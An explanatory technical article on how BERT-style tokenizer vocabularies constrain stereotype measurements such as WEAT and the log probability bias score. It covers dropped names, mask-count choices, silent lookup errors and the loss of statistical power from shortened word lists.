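# How tokenizer vocabularies limit stereotype tests for masked language models

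## Background: masked language models, tokenizers and stereotype tests

A masked language model is a neural network trained to recover hidden pieces of a text from the words on both sides. The best-known example is BERT, which Google published in 2018. Since the model assigns a probability to everything that could fill a blank, researchers also use it to look for stereotypes. For example, they write a sentence such as "____ is a programmer" and compare the probability of "he" with the probability of "she". Researchers can compare only what the model can put in the blank, which depends on the tokenizer, a separate program whose vocabulary is fixed before training begins.

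### What the model returns for a blank

The tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Each token is an entry in the vocabulary and can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, 3.3 billion words in all. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and had the model predict each one. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged. They hid words because a network that reads in both directions would otherwise see the word it has to predict. The mask token doesn't appear when people later adapt the model to ordinary tasks, and using a mixture reduces this mismatch.

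The position that the model has to fill is the mask slot. For each slot the network computes a score $z_v$ for every entry $v$ of the vocabulary $V$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}$$

Every vocabulary entry gets a nonzero probability, and the 30,000 probabilities sum to one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that, in code, the result for each prediction is as long as the vocabulary. During training, the penalty for a slot is $-\log P$ of the original token (the cross-entropy loss), so the network improves by moving probability toward that token and away from all the others. Because the probabilities are shares of a fixed total, a drop for "she" may only mean that "it" gained some. A string without its own vocabulary entry has no probability listed in the output.

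In 2026, masked language models are mostly used for classification, retrieval and measurement in social science, tasks that require reading text but not generating it. *Ethic-BERT* (2025), for example, classifies content as ethical or non-ethical, and *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) is a primer for the social science work. The leading chat systems instead generate text from left to right, predicting each token only from the tokens before it.

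### How a vocabulary comes about

A neural network needs a vocabulary of fixed size, but people keep coining words and names. This problem arose early in machine translation. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, noted that translation systems typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. Of 100 rare words they examined from their German training data, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. They proposed keeping frequent words whole and building rare ones from smaller units, which they found by adapting byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression algorithm from 1994.

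BPE starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols within the words of the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a lesson in an online course, uses a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 times), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The most frequent pair is u+g, which occurs 20 times, so "ug" becomes the first new entry. The second is "un", which occurs 16 times. The third merge joins "h" to "ug", which occur together 15 times, and "hug" becomes a single token. "Pug" is still two tokens, "p" and "ug", and would remain so if the vocabulary were full at this point.

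BERT uses a relative of BPE called WordPiece, which Schuster and Nakajima devised in 2012 for Japanese and Korean, as the history *Between words and characters* (2021) recounts. The loop is the same and the choice of pair differs. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, set the two rules side by side. Writing $\#(a,b)$ for the number of times $a$ stands directly before $b$, each algorithm merges the pair with the highest score:

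$$\text{BPE: } \#(a,b) \qquad\qquad \text{WordPiece: } \frac{\#(a,b)}{\#(a)\,\#(b)}$$

Dividing by the frequencies of the parts gives higher scores to pairs whose parts seldom occur apart. In the toy corpus, g+s scores 5/(20 × 5), or 1/20, which is higher than u+g's score of 20/(36 × 20), or 1/36.

Google never released the WordPiece training code, and Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* calls this formula a best guess. That caution seems right, because the ratio, read literally, favours rare pairs. Two adjacent characters that each occur only once in the corpus score 1, more than any frequent pair can. *Between words and characters* instead describes the rule as merging pairs that raise the likelihood a simple language model gives to the training text. A merge that applies ten thousand times can raise that likelihood far more than one that applies once, so on this account frequency counts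 in a pair's favour.

A word gets its own vocabulary entry only if a chain of merges builds it before the vocabulary is full, and common strings tend to be built first. Lesci and colleagues treat the outcome as a ranking with an arbitrary cutoff. If the limit is 32,000, the 32,000th string gets an entry and the next one doesn't, though the two may be about equally common. By comparing strings on either side of the cutoff, they estimated that left-to-right models with 850 million parameters gave a string roughly 2.7 times as much probability when it had its own token as they would have without one.

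First names follow the same pattern. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers of recent large language models. The odds that a name was a single token in at least one tokenizer were 2.94 times as high for each one-standard-deviation increase in the name's log frequency, and 0.51 times as high for each one-standard-deviation increase in its length.

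### Whole names, split names and unknown words

BERT's tokenizer first breaks the text at spaces and punctuation. It then goes through each word from the left, each time taking the longest string that matches a vocabulary entry, as Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*. In their example, "johanson" becomes "johan" and "##son", where the two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. BPE tokenizers apply their merges in the order they learned them, so they may cut the same word in a different place. Because BERT's tokenizer splits at spaces and punctuation first, no phrase or hyphenated name can be a single token, however common it is.

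"Nancy" is a single-token word for BERT, with its own vocabulary entry, so the model can predict it in one mask slot. "Tobey" has no entry, and *What's in a Name?* (2020) gives its split as "To" and "##bey". The paper suggests that BERT may have trouble with "To", which is also a very common preposition. "Tobey" is a multi-token word and is out-of-vocabulary for masked prediction, because BERT can process its pieces as input but none of the model's 30,000 output probabilities is for the whole name.

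How a name is split depends on the tokenizer as well as the name. RoBERTa is a masked language model like BERT but has a BPE vocabulary, and An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, found that it splits "Nancy" into "N" and "ancy". The split may also depend on the name's position, because tokenizers of RoBERTa's type store a preceding space as part of the word. "Nancy" at the start of a text is therefore a different string from "Nancy" in the middle of a sentence. Spelling also affects the split. In an example from Nayeem and Rafiei, "Emily" is one token, but "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee".

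BERT does not treat any of these split names as an unknown word. It has a separate token for words that it cannot assemble from its pieces, and replacing a word with that token loses the spelling. In Hugging Face's toy vocabulary this happens to "mug", because no word in the corpus contained an "m". In BERT itself it happens only when a word contains a character that the vocabulary lacks or, as *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) points out, is longer than 100 characters, so an ordinary English first name will hardly ever become an unknown token. RoBERTa's tokenizer doesn't need an unknown token, because it works on bytes and 256 byte values are enough to write any character. The model therefore receives the name's letters in usable form, and the difficulty arises only on the output side.

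### From reaction times to word vectors

Many of the words in stereotype tests come from psychology. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. A participant sorts words using two keys, each of which serves two categories at once. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words; in another round, the pairings are swapped. People answer faster when the two categories on a key seem to belong together, and the test measures this difference in speed. Researchers usually summarize it as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two mean log response times divided by their standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is large. The 1998 study found 1.35 for flowers and insects, with 32 participants.

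Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the procedure to word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). An embedding gives each word a vector, in their case 300 numbers computed from the words that occur near it, so words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures the similarity of two vectors instead of reaction time. It needs two target sets of equal size, which stand for the groups or things under study, and two attribute sets, which stand for the traits. Each word in these sets is a stimulus. Caliskan and colleagues took the stimuli from the psychological studies where they could, but dropped some names that were too rare in their corpus.

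| | Flowers and insects | European American and African American names |
|---|---|---|
| First target set | aster, clover, rose, tulip | Adam, Harry, Katie, Nancy |
| Second target set | ant, flea, moth, weevil | Jerome, Ebony, Latisha, Nichelle |
| Pleasant attributes | caress, freedom, health | caress, freedom, health |
| Unpleasant attributes | abuse, filth, murder | abuse, filth, murder |
| *d* in the IAT | 1.35 | 1.17 |
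| *d* in WEAT | 1.50 | 1.41 |

The full sets are longer, with 25 flowers and 25 insects in the first test and 32 names on each side in the second.

The calculation starts from a single target word $w$. Its association is its average cosine similarity to the words in one attribute set, $A$, minus its average similarity to those in the other, $B$:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(\vec{w},\vec{a}) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

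Suppose, to invent some numbers, that "tulip" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.10 with the unpleasant ones. Its association is then 0.20. The test statistic adds up these values over the first target set, $X$, and subtracts the sum over the second, $Y$:

$$T(X,Y) = \sum_{w \in X} s(w,A,B) - \sum_{w \in Y} s(w,A,B)$$

The effect size takes means instead of sums and divides by the standard deviation over all the target words together:

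$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

When the two target sets are the same size, $d$ cannot exceed 2, because a gap between the sets also increases the standard deviation it is divided by. A value of 1.50 therefore means that the flowers and the insects hardly overlap. The difference in cosine may still be small, because even a small gap gives a large $d$ if nearly every word shares it.

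A high $d$ might still be an accident of how the vectors happen to lie in space, which is why, as *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains, WEAT comes with a permutation test. Pool the target words, deal them out at random into two new sets of equal size $X_i$ and $Y_i$, and compute the statistic again. The p-value is the share of all such divisions that beat the real one:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of divisions with } T(X_i,Y_i) > T(X,Y)}{\text{number of all divisions}}$$

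Caliskan and colleagues describe permuting the attribute words, but their formula re-divides the targets. Fifty flowers and insects can be divided into two equal sets in about 126 trillion ways, so in practice people sample the divisions; *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) used 100,000. Shorter lists allow far fewer divisions: 12,870 with eight words a side, and only 252 with five. With 252, each division that scores higher than the real one adds 0.004 to the p-value. Losing stimuli therefore makes a test less able to tell a pattern from chance, whatever the model has learned.

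Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing their effect sizes with the human ones, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words and nothing in the test corresponds to variation between people. The effect sizes also need care because some changed substantially when they repeated the tests with vectors from a different algorithm and a smaller body of news text. The effect for flowers and insects barely moved, from 1.50 to 1.54, but the one for European American and African American names fell from 1.41 to 0.58, and the one for names of young and old people fell from 1.21 to −0.08. They attribute this to the less common stimuli, especially names, which occur too rarely in the smaller corpus to get reliable vectors. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises caution with WEAT results, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically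 overestimates bias.

Names are problematic stimuli even when they are frequent. In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) compared several descendants of WEAT and called the usual name lists inaccurate and old-fashioned. A first name suggests age, gender and religion as well as race, so a difference between two lists of names may not reflect a difference between two racial groups. Husse and Spitz tried group terms as well as names, but found that English has no single word for some groups, especially those that combine race and gender.

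WEAT also assumes that a word has one vector, but BERT gives a word a different vector in every sentence. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) applied WEAT to BERT's vectors in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* and found no significant association in any of five tests. They then combined the probabilities that BERT returns for a mask slot into a log probability bias score (LPBS), and with this score all five associations were significant.

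## Why a masked-word probe can score only one token

LPBS measures how much an attribute such as "programmer" changes the relative probability of two target words, such as "he" and "she", in the same blank. The calculation uses a template sentence and two probabilities from BERT for each target.

### Building the score

The first measurement leaves the attribute visible. BERT receives "____ is a programmer", and the tester looks up the probability of "he" in the blank. Kurita and colleagues, who used the version of BERT that converts all text to lower case, call this the target probability, $p_{tgt}$. It means little on its own, because "he" may be likely in any sentence of this form. *The BIAS Detection Framework* points out that the training text may mention men more often.

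The second reading therefore hides the attribute as well. BERT receives "____ is a ____", and the tester looks up "he" in the first of the two slots. This is the prior probability, $p_{prior}$. The association between a target $t$ and an attribute $a$ is the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\text{asc}(t,a) = \log \frac{p_{tgt}(t \mid a)}{p_{prior}(t)}$$

A positive value means that the attribute made the target more likely, and a negative value that it made the target less likely. LPBS is the difference between two targets:

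$$\text{LPBS}(a) = \text{asc}(\text{he},a) - \text{asc}(\text{she},a)$$

The probabilities in this example are invented for illustration:

| | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| "____ is a programmer" | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| "____ is a ____" (first slot) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Ratio | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Natural logarithm of the ratio | 0.405 | −0.288 |

The LPBS is 0.405 − (−0.288) = 0.693, which is the logarithm of 2. "He" is 2.5 times as likely as "she" when "programmer" is hidden and 5 times as likely when it is visible, so revealing the word doubles the odds of "he" against "she".

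Now suppose that "nurse" gives 0.12 for "he" and 0.10 for "she". "He" is still more likely, but its probability has fallen from 0.20, while the probability of "she" has risen from 0.08. The LPBS is −0.73. Comparing only 0.12 with 0.10 would have suggested that BERT associates nursing with men.

The formula becomes simpler if we go back to the scores from which BERT computes its probabilities. Softmax divides by the same total for every word in a slot, so the total cancels when we compare two words. Writing $z$ for the score of a vocabulary entry, we get:

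$$\text{LPBS}(a) = (z_{he} - z_{she})_{\text{attribute visible}} - (z_{he} - z_{she})_{\text{attribute hidden}}$$

LPBS uses four numbers, each the score of a single vocabulary entry. The result does not depend on whether "it" or "this" takes most of the probability in the slot.

### From one pair of words to a whole test

The Categorical Bias Score, which Ahn and Oh proposed in 2021, is related to LPBS but can compare more than two groups. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) describes a Python package that implements both. The Categorical Bias Score computes the same log ratio as LPBS for each group's word and takes the variance of the results, so it works only if every group's word has an entry in the vocabulary.

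When each group has several words, *The BIAS Detection Framework* averages the words' log ratios, while Husse and Spitz add up the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The choice matters a lot for rare names. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group has two names. The common name has a probability of 0.01 whether or not the attribute is visible, and the rare name's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004. The average of the log ratios is 0.69, but the logarithm of the pooled ratio is only 0.03, so the rare name has almost no effect on the pooled score even though it has its own vocabulary entry.

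To get an effect size like the one in WEAT, testers compute LPBS for every word in two attribute sets, $A$ and $B$:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \text{LPBS}(a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \text{LPBS}(b)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}_{w \in A \cup B} \text{LPBS}(w)}$$

The standard deviation and the permutation test use the attributes, whereas in WEAT they use the targets. *The BIAS Detection Framework* suggests this is because Kurita and colleagues left out many target words, and the few that remained could not give a useful measure of spread.

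### One slot, one vocabulary entry

The four numbers for "he" and "she" can be read directly from the model's output, but a word that the tokenizer splits has no such number. Vanroy (2019) raised this problem in *get probability of multi token word in mask position*, a question on a programmers' forum. Given "I ____ you", BERT assigned a probability of 0.67 to "love" and 0.008 to "hate". Vanroy also wanted the probability of "reprimand", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "rep", "##rim" and "##and". The output layer, the last step of the network, computes one score per vocabulary entry, so it computes no score for "reprimand" as a whole word.

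Each of the three pieces of "reprimand" has a score in the slot, but none of these scores measures the whole word. The slot holds exactly one token, and the next token is already "you", so the probability of "rep" is the probability that the text reads "I rep you".

A masked-word probe also can't score a split name with a single mask. BERT splits "Tobey" after "To", so the probe can return a probability for "To" in "[MASK] is a programmer" but not for "Tobey". A low probability for "To" isn't evidence of how BERT associates Tobey with programming, because a preposition rarely comes before "is". To score the whole name, the tester would need one mask for each piece and a way to combine the predictions.

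The one-token limit comes from the standard output layer in BERT and RoBERTa, which has a fixed list of entries, rather than from masking itself. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a masked language model that replaces all the characters of a word with one mask and then spells the word out. Like BERT, the model computes a vector for the mask from the text on both sides. A second, small network then works through the word's characters from left to right, combining the vector with the characters so far at each step. The model multiplies the probabilities of successive pieces to get the probability of one way of splitting the word. Such a model could, in principle, give a probability for "Tobey" from a single mask.

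### The hidden side and the visible side

The one-token limit applies only to the masked word. The rest of the sentence is input, which the tokenizer can split into any number of tokens. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) relied on this in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* to test professions. In the sentence "My son is a medical records technician", for example, they masked "son" and left the profession in place. BERT then processed all the tokens of the profession and returned a probability for "son", which has its own entry in BERT's vocabulary.

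Bartl and colleagues combined 60 professions, five templates and 18 phrases for people, making 5,400 sentences each in English and German. Some of these phrases have two words, such as "my mother", but they still fit the one-token rule because only the noun was hidden and "my" was left visible. This works because "my mother" and "my father" differ by a single token. It would not work for "African American" and "European American", because the word that differs is only part of each label, and hiding the noun would hide "American", which both labels share.

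LPBS therefore allows the trait to be a phrase of any length but requires the group term to be a single token. In most stereotype tests, names are group terms, so the restriction applies to the words that tokenizers are most likely to split. Testers can instead mask the trait and leave the name visible, but then the trait has to be a single token and the score measures something different.

### The prior for a longer attribute

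An attribute can have any number of tokens while it is visible. But LPBS also masks the attribute to compute the prior, so whoever runs the test has to decide how many masks to put in its place.

Bartl and colleagues used one mask per token. For the medical records technician, the prior sentence is "My ____ is a ____ ____ ____", which is as long as the sentence that names the profession and differs only in that the profession is masked. But the number of masks still provides information about the missing words. In "____ is a ____", the last mask could stand for "doctor" or "comedy", whereas two masks after "a" could stand for "former footballer" or "small village". There is no reason to expect "he" and "she" to have the same odds in both cases.

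Another option is to use one mask regardless of the attribute's length. Every attribute then has the same prior, but if an attribute has several tokens, the sentence with the attribute visible is longer than the one with it masked. The ratio therefore mixes the effect of the attribute with that of the extra tokens.

The phrase "software engineer" is at least two tokens. In this example, again with invented numbers, "he" is 4.5 times as likely as "she" when the phrase is visible.

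| Prior sentence | Odds of "he" to "she" in the prior | LPBS |
|---|---|---|
| "____ is a ____" | 2.5 | log(4.5/2.5) = 0.59 |
| "____ is a ____ ____" | 3.0 | log(4.5/3.0) = 0.41 |

Nothing has changed in BERT or in the sentence about the software engineer, and yet the score has dropped by almost a third.

A tester can also avoid the choice by shortening the text. Bartl and colleagues took their professions from US labour statistics and cut "Bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks" down to "bookkeeper", partly to make it more likely that BERT's vocabulary included the word. The shorter term is easier to mask, but it is not quite the same occupation as the one the statistics cover. *The BIAS Detection Framework* shortens the template instead. Its initial template was just the target followed by the attribute, because complete sentences are hard to build from templates in languages with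 grammatical gender. The prior for a one-token attribute is then computed from two masks in a row, with no words around them.

How much the number of masks distorts the result depends on what the tester computes from the scores. If every attribute has one mask and the rest of the sentence stays the same, all attributes share one prior. That prior shifts every LPBS by the same amount, so it cancels out of the effect size. With one mask per token, longer attributes have different priors from shorter ones, and the prior no longer cancels. If a test's career words were mostly split into several tokens and its family words mostly whole, part of the measured bias could come from the number of masks.

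Results that depend on the sign of the score are more easily changed. Kurita and colleagues also scored a list of technology skills and job titles from a Maryland county's payroll, and reported that 88.5% of the titles were more strongly associated with men. A title counts as male if its LPBS is above zero. Official job titles are often phrases, and a shift like the 0.18 in the example would be enough to move a title with a score of 0.1 below zero.

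Kurita and colleagues don't make clear in their paper which prior they used for these results. They replace the attribute with the mask token, and their only worked example, "programmer", has a single mask. Finding out how the method handles a two-token attribute would require checking the released code. Husse and Spitz consulted that code and mention comments in it about turning nouns into adjectives and limiting the word lists to BERT's vocabulary, but they don't report how many masks a longer attribute gets. The masking behind the 2019 figures is therefore unconfirmed, and it would be unsafe to assume that later implementations use the same masking.

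In German, the problem can affect the two genders differently. Bartl and colleagues translated each profession into a masculine and a feminine form, most of the latter with the added ending "-in". If the tokenizer needs an extra piece for that ending, the prior for "my mother" has one more mask than the prior for "my father". They concluded that the method does not suit German and attributed this to the language's grammatical gender marking. Unequal mask counts might also contribute, but their explanation doesn't depend on them.

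### Silent lookup errors

A tester who asks for a word that has no entry would hope for an error message. Often the software returns a number instead.

In Vanroy's example, the function that converts a token to its position in the vocabulary accepted "reprimand" and returned the position of the unknown token. The model gives the unknown token a probability too, so a script that uses this position gets a plausible probability for the wrong token. If one of two names is missing from the vocabulary, LPBS compares the other name with the unknown token. If both are missing, the script uses the unknown token for both, and LPBS is exactly zero, which looks like a finding of no bias.

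Capital letters can cause the same error. In the lower-case version of BERT, a direct lookup of "Nancy" fails even though "nancy" is in the vocabulary, because the lookup skips the tokenizer's lowercasing step.

Other programs use the first piece of a split word. An earlier version of Hugging Face's fill-in-the-blank tool did this and printed a warning. Lightrun's *fill-mask target for full words not enabled?*, a copy of a user's bug report, describes a case where the user asked for the probability of "damnation" after the word "eternal" and the tool replaced it with "damn". The user could see the substitution, but such a warning is easy to miss in a batch of several thousand sentences.

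The source code in FairLangProc's documentation takes only the first piece of a split word and gives no warning. One example compares "John", "Mamadouk" and "Liu". If the tokenizer splits "Mamadouk", as it does most rare names, the code scores only the name's opening letters. Two names that begin with the same piece would get identical scores, and LPBS would again be zero whatever the attribute. The code also always uses one mask for the attribute when it computes the prior, however long the attribute is.

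The same code has a fault unrelated to tokenizers. It inserts the attribute with Python's text replacement function, but passes the position of a slot, 0 or 1, where the function expects the number of replacements to make. When the target is in the first slot, "engineer" therefore goes into the first blank instead of the second, and the program looks up "he" in "engineer is a ____". When the target is in the second slot, the attribute isn't inserted at all. Both cases produce a plausible number, so a user who didn't print the finished sentences would have little reason to suspect an error.

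Researchers sometimes score only part of a term on purpose. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) applies the same log ratio to household objects and rooms, using only "curtain" for "shower curtain" and only "living" for "living room". Using one mask for each word gave no better results. Readers of that study know which token each score belongs to. "Curtain" can reasonably stand in for a shower curtain, but the opening letters of a name rarely identify a person, let alone a group.

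Husse and Spitz found that some rare words had probabilities too low for the precision of the computer's arithmetic, so the program returned "not a number". That error is easy to notice. To catch errors that give no such signal, a tester can first run each target through the tokenizer, in the position and spelling it will have in the sentence, and accept it only if the result is one token and not the unknown token.

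## How a word list is cut down to a model's vocabulary

Most of the words in stereotype tests are older than the models, and nobody chose them to suit a tokenizer. When some of them turn out not to be single tokens, testers commonly delete those words and run the test on the rest. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put each stimulus into the form the vocabulary uses, with or without capital letters.
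2. Add a word-start marker if the tokenizer has one.
3. Look up the result in the vocabulary.
4. Drop the stimulus if it has no entry.
5. If the two target sets now differ in size, delete words from the larger one until they match.

The remaining words form the reduced list. The fourth step is the obvious cause of lost words, but a mistake or an arbitrary choice in any other step also changes which words are left.

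### Capital letters and word-start markers

BERT has a cased version, which keeps capital letters, and an uncased version, which converts text to lower case. Each has its own vocabulary. A script that doesn't convert the word list to lower case before checking it against the uncased vocabulary will drop every name on the list, as well as "NASA" and "Einstein" from WEAT's science words. Converting to lower case is a mistake with the cased version, because its entry for a common name is normally capitalized. The uncased version also removes accents, so "José" has to become "jose" before the lookup.

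Even a correct script will get different lists from the cased and uncased versions of a model. "Ebony" is on WEAT's list of African American names and is also a kind of wood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a string needs about 1,000 occurrences to get a vocabulary entry, and that the training text contains "Ebony" 600 times and "ebony" 700 times. Neither gets an entry in the cased vocabulary. The uncased version lowercases both, so "ebony" has 1,300 occurrences and gets an entry. The test can then keep the name, but the probability the model gives "ebony" partly reflects the word's use for the wood.

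Caliskan and colleagues had a similar difficulty with names such as "Will" when they compared the vectors of 50 androgynous names with census data. They measured each vector's distance from the average of all the name vectors and discarded the 20% that were least like names, a check that a vocabulary lookup doesn't include.

Husse and Spitz used uncased BERT for LPBS because they needed it to keep enough stimuli. They used cased BERT, which had given more significant results in earlier work, for the methods that compare vectors. Their comparison of LPBS with those methods is therefore also a comparison of two models.

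The second step matters for tokenizers that store a preceding space as part of the word, as RoBERTa's does. In *The Fill-Mask Association Test*, the manual for an R package that automates masked-word tests, Bao (2026) states that ALBERT and XLM-RoBERTa need a space marker on every word in the slot. RoBERTa needs one unless the word starts the sentence.

*UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (Li, Khot and colleagues, 2020) includes the template "John got off the flight to visit Mary. ____ was a senator." The slot begins a sentence but not the text, so a space precedes it, and RoBERTa's entry for "John" needs the marker for a preceding space. This marker is easy to leave out by mistake. Without it, the lookup may fail, and the tester loses a name that the model could have predicted. The lookup may also return the wrong entry, because the vocabulary has entries for strings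 of letters inside longer words.

Bao's package chooses settings for a model based on keywords in the model's name, such as "uncased" or "roberta". According to the manual, the developer can't check all models, and users should change the settings where necessary. If an uncased model's name contained none of the keywords, the package would keep the capital letters in the test words, and the test could lose every name in its word list.

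### Dropping words and balancing the sets

When a word has no entry, Bao's package prints a warning and by default replaces the probability with a missing value. According to the change log on R-universe (2026), releases before April 2024 could fail to identify such words if the user had a newer version of a supporting library. Anyone reusing results from that period may want to repeat the lookup.

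Researchers were already cutting word lists before BERT. The psychological study behind the race test used 50 European American and 50 African American names. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first version of the WEAT paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) removed 18 of the African American names as too rare, although the corpus contained 840 billion words. They then deleted 18 European American names at random to keep the sets equal, including "Ian", "Todd" and "Wendy", none of which is rare. In another test, which used names from a study of job applications, 16 names per group remained with one set of word vectors and 18 with another.

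Li and colleagues filtered their lists for masked language models but not for question-answering models, which pick out a stretch of text and can therefore score a name of any length. They started with 70 names for each gender, 69 countries, 15 ethnic labels and 11 religions. Four of the ethnic labels, "African-American", "Middle-Eastern", "Native American" and "South-American", contain a space or a hyphen, so none of them can be a single BERT token. Seven of the religions came from a ranking that Li and colleagues had already limited to single-token names.

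Deleting words at random to balance the sets makes the result depend on which words remain. If one side has 5 names left and the other has 32, there are 201,376 ways to choose which 5 of the 32 to keep. A tester could repeat the random deletion many times and report the range of effect sizes, which takes little computation once the vectors or probabilities are available.

The group that loses more names to the vocabulary limit keeps its most common ones, while the other group keeps a random selection. A difference between the two sets may therefore partly reflect how common the names are.

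### What happened to the race test on BERT

Kurita and colleagues used the filter when they applied WEAT to BERT as a baseline for LPBS. They put the stimuli into short templates, such as "T is A" for pleasantness and "T likes A" for careers, where T is the target and A the attribute. To get a vector for one of the two words, they masked the other and took the output of BERT's last layer. They removed target words that BERT's vocabulary lacked, then deleted words at random to make the target sets equal in size. They write that they deleted from the smaller set, but they presumably mean the larger one, since deleting from the smaller set would have widened the gap.

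Only five of the 32 African American names in WEAT's list (16%) were in the vocabulary, so after balancing, the test compared five names from each group.

WEAT on BERT doesn't strictly need this filter, because BERT computes vectors for the pieces of a split name. Keeping split names avoids shortening the word list, but the result can depend on which pieces are used. Husse and Spitz averaged the vectors of the pieces and concluded that using only the first or only the last piece made no apparent difference. However, in their test comparing names of European American men with names of African American women, BERT's effect size was 1.36 with first pieces and 0.09 with last pieces.

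As a control, Kurita and colleagues also applied WEAT with the same reduced lists to GloVe, the word vectors in which Caliskan and colleagues found the original effects. GloVe has vectors for all 32 African American names, so any change from the original result must come from the shortened lists. The table gives the effect sizes, with an asterisk for p < 0.01.

| Test | WEAT on GloVe, original lists | WEAT on GloVe, reduced lists | WEAT on BERT, reduced lists | LPBS on BERT |
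|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.50* | 1.543* | 0.669 | 0.874* |
| European American and African American, pleasantness | 1.41* | 1.012 | 1.003 | 0.886* |
| Male and female, career and family | 1.81* | 1.814* | 0.505 | 1.126* |
| Male and female, math and arts | 1.06 | 1.061 | 0.676 | 0.850* |
| Male and female, science and arts | 1.24* | 1.246* | 0.882 | 0.957* |

The first two columns of results differ only in the word lists. In the three gender tests, the effect sizes agree to within 0.01, so the filter probably removed few words or none. The test of math and arts has no asterisk in the control, but it did not lose significance, because its original p-value was already 0.018. Only the race test was significant with the original list but not with the reduced one. Kurita and colleagues attribute this to the five names.

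The second and third columns use the same lists with different vectors. For flowers and insects, GloVe gives a strong, significant effect and BERT a weaker one that is not significant, so the difference must come from the vectors or how they were extracted. For the race test, the effect sizes are almost the same, 1.012 and 1.003, and neither is significant.

GloVe has the racial association, but in the control it also fails WEAT when the test is limited to the same few names used for BERT. The BERT result is therefore very little evidence about whether BERT's vectors have the association, or whether WEAT can detect it in them.

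We can't tell from the control what result WEAT would have given for BERT with all 32 names on each side. Husse and Spitz report the closest result, an effect size of 0.81 from averaging word pieces, but they used the cased version of BERT and different templates.

### The statistical cost of a short list

With $n$ target words a side, the number of divisions available to WEAT's permutation test is

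$$N = \binom{2n}{n} = \frac{(2n)!}{n!\,n!}$$

The real division is one of the $N$ possible divisions. If the test counts ties, the p-value is the share of divisions that score at least as high as the real one, so it cannot be lower than $1/N$. With four words a side there are 70 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, and no association, however strong, can reach the 0.01 threshold. With five a side there are 252 divisions, and the real one must rank first or second for the p-value to fall below 0.01.

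Caliskan and colleagues' formula counts only divisions that score higher than the real one, so p = 0 when the real division scores highest. With four words a side, this would happen by chance once in 70 tests, more often than a threshold of 0.01 should allow. Husse and Spitz point out that a later adaptation of WEAT to sentences counts ties and is more conservative. A two-sided test is stricter still, because swapping the two sets gives the same score with the opposite sign. This doubles the smallest p-value, to 0.029 with four words a side and 0.008 with five.

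The lower limit is only part of the cost, because short lists also require a larger effect. If we divide the words at random many times, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of $2s/\sqrt{2n-1}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation in the denominator of the effect size $d$. The observed difference is $d \times s$, so it lies

$$z = \frac{d\sqrt{2n-1}}{2}$$

standard deviations above zero. A normal curve turns $z$ into an approximate p-value. The original race test, with $d$ = 1.41 and 32 names a side, gives $z$ = 5.6 and p of about 0.00000001, which agrees with the published figure.

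| Words a side | Divisions | Smallest p, counting ties | Approximate *d* needed for p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | impossible |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | impossible |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00008 | 1.20 |
| 25 | 126 trillion | practically 0 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 1.8 quintillion | practically 0 | 0.59 |

For the control, with $d$ = 1.012 and five names a side, the approximation gives p = 0.065. The same effect size with 32 names a side would give about p = 0.00003. Even if the effect size had stayed at 1.41, five names a side would have given about p = 0.017. The approximation is rough for lists this short, but it suggests that the race test had little chance of reaching p = 0.01 whatever the vectors contained.

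The shorter list may also have affected the result for flowers and insects. With all 25 words on each side, BERT's effect of 0.669 would have been at the threshold for significance. Kurita and colleagues concluded that WEAT is not an effective measure for BERT's vectors, and the lost words may partly explain that conclusion. All five effects on BERT are in the stereotyped direction.

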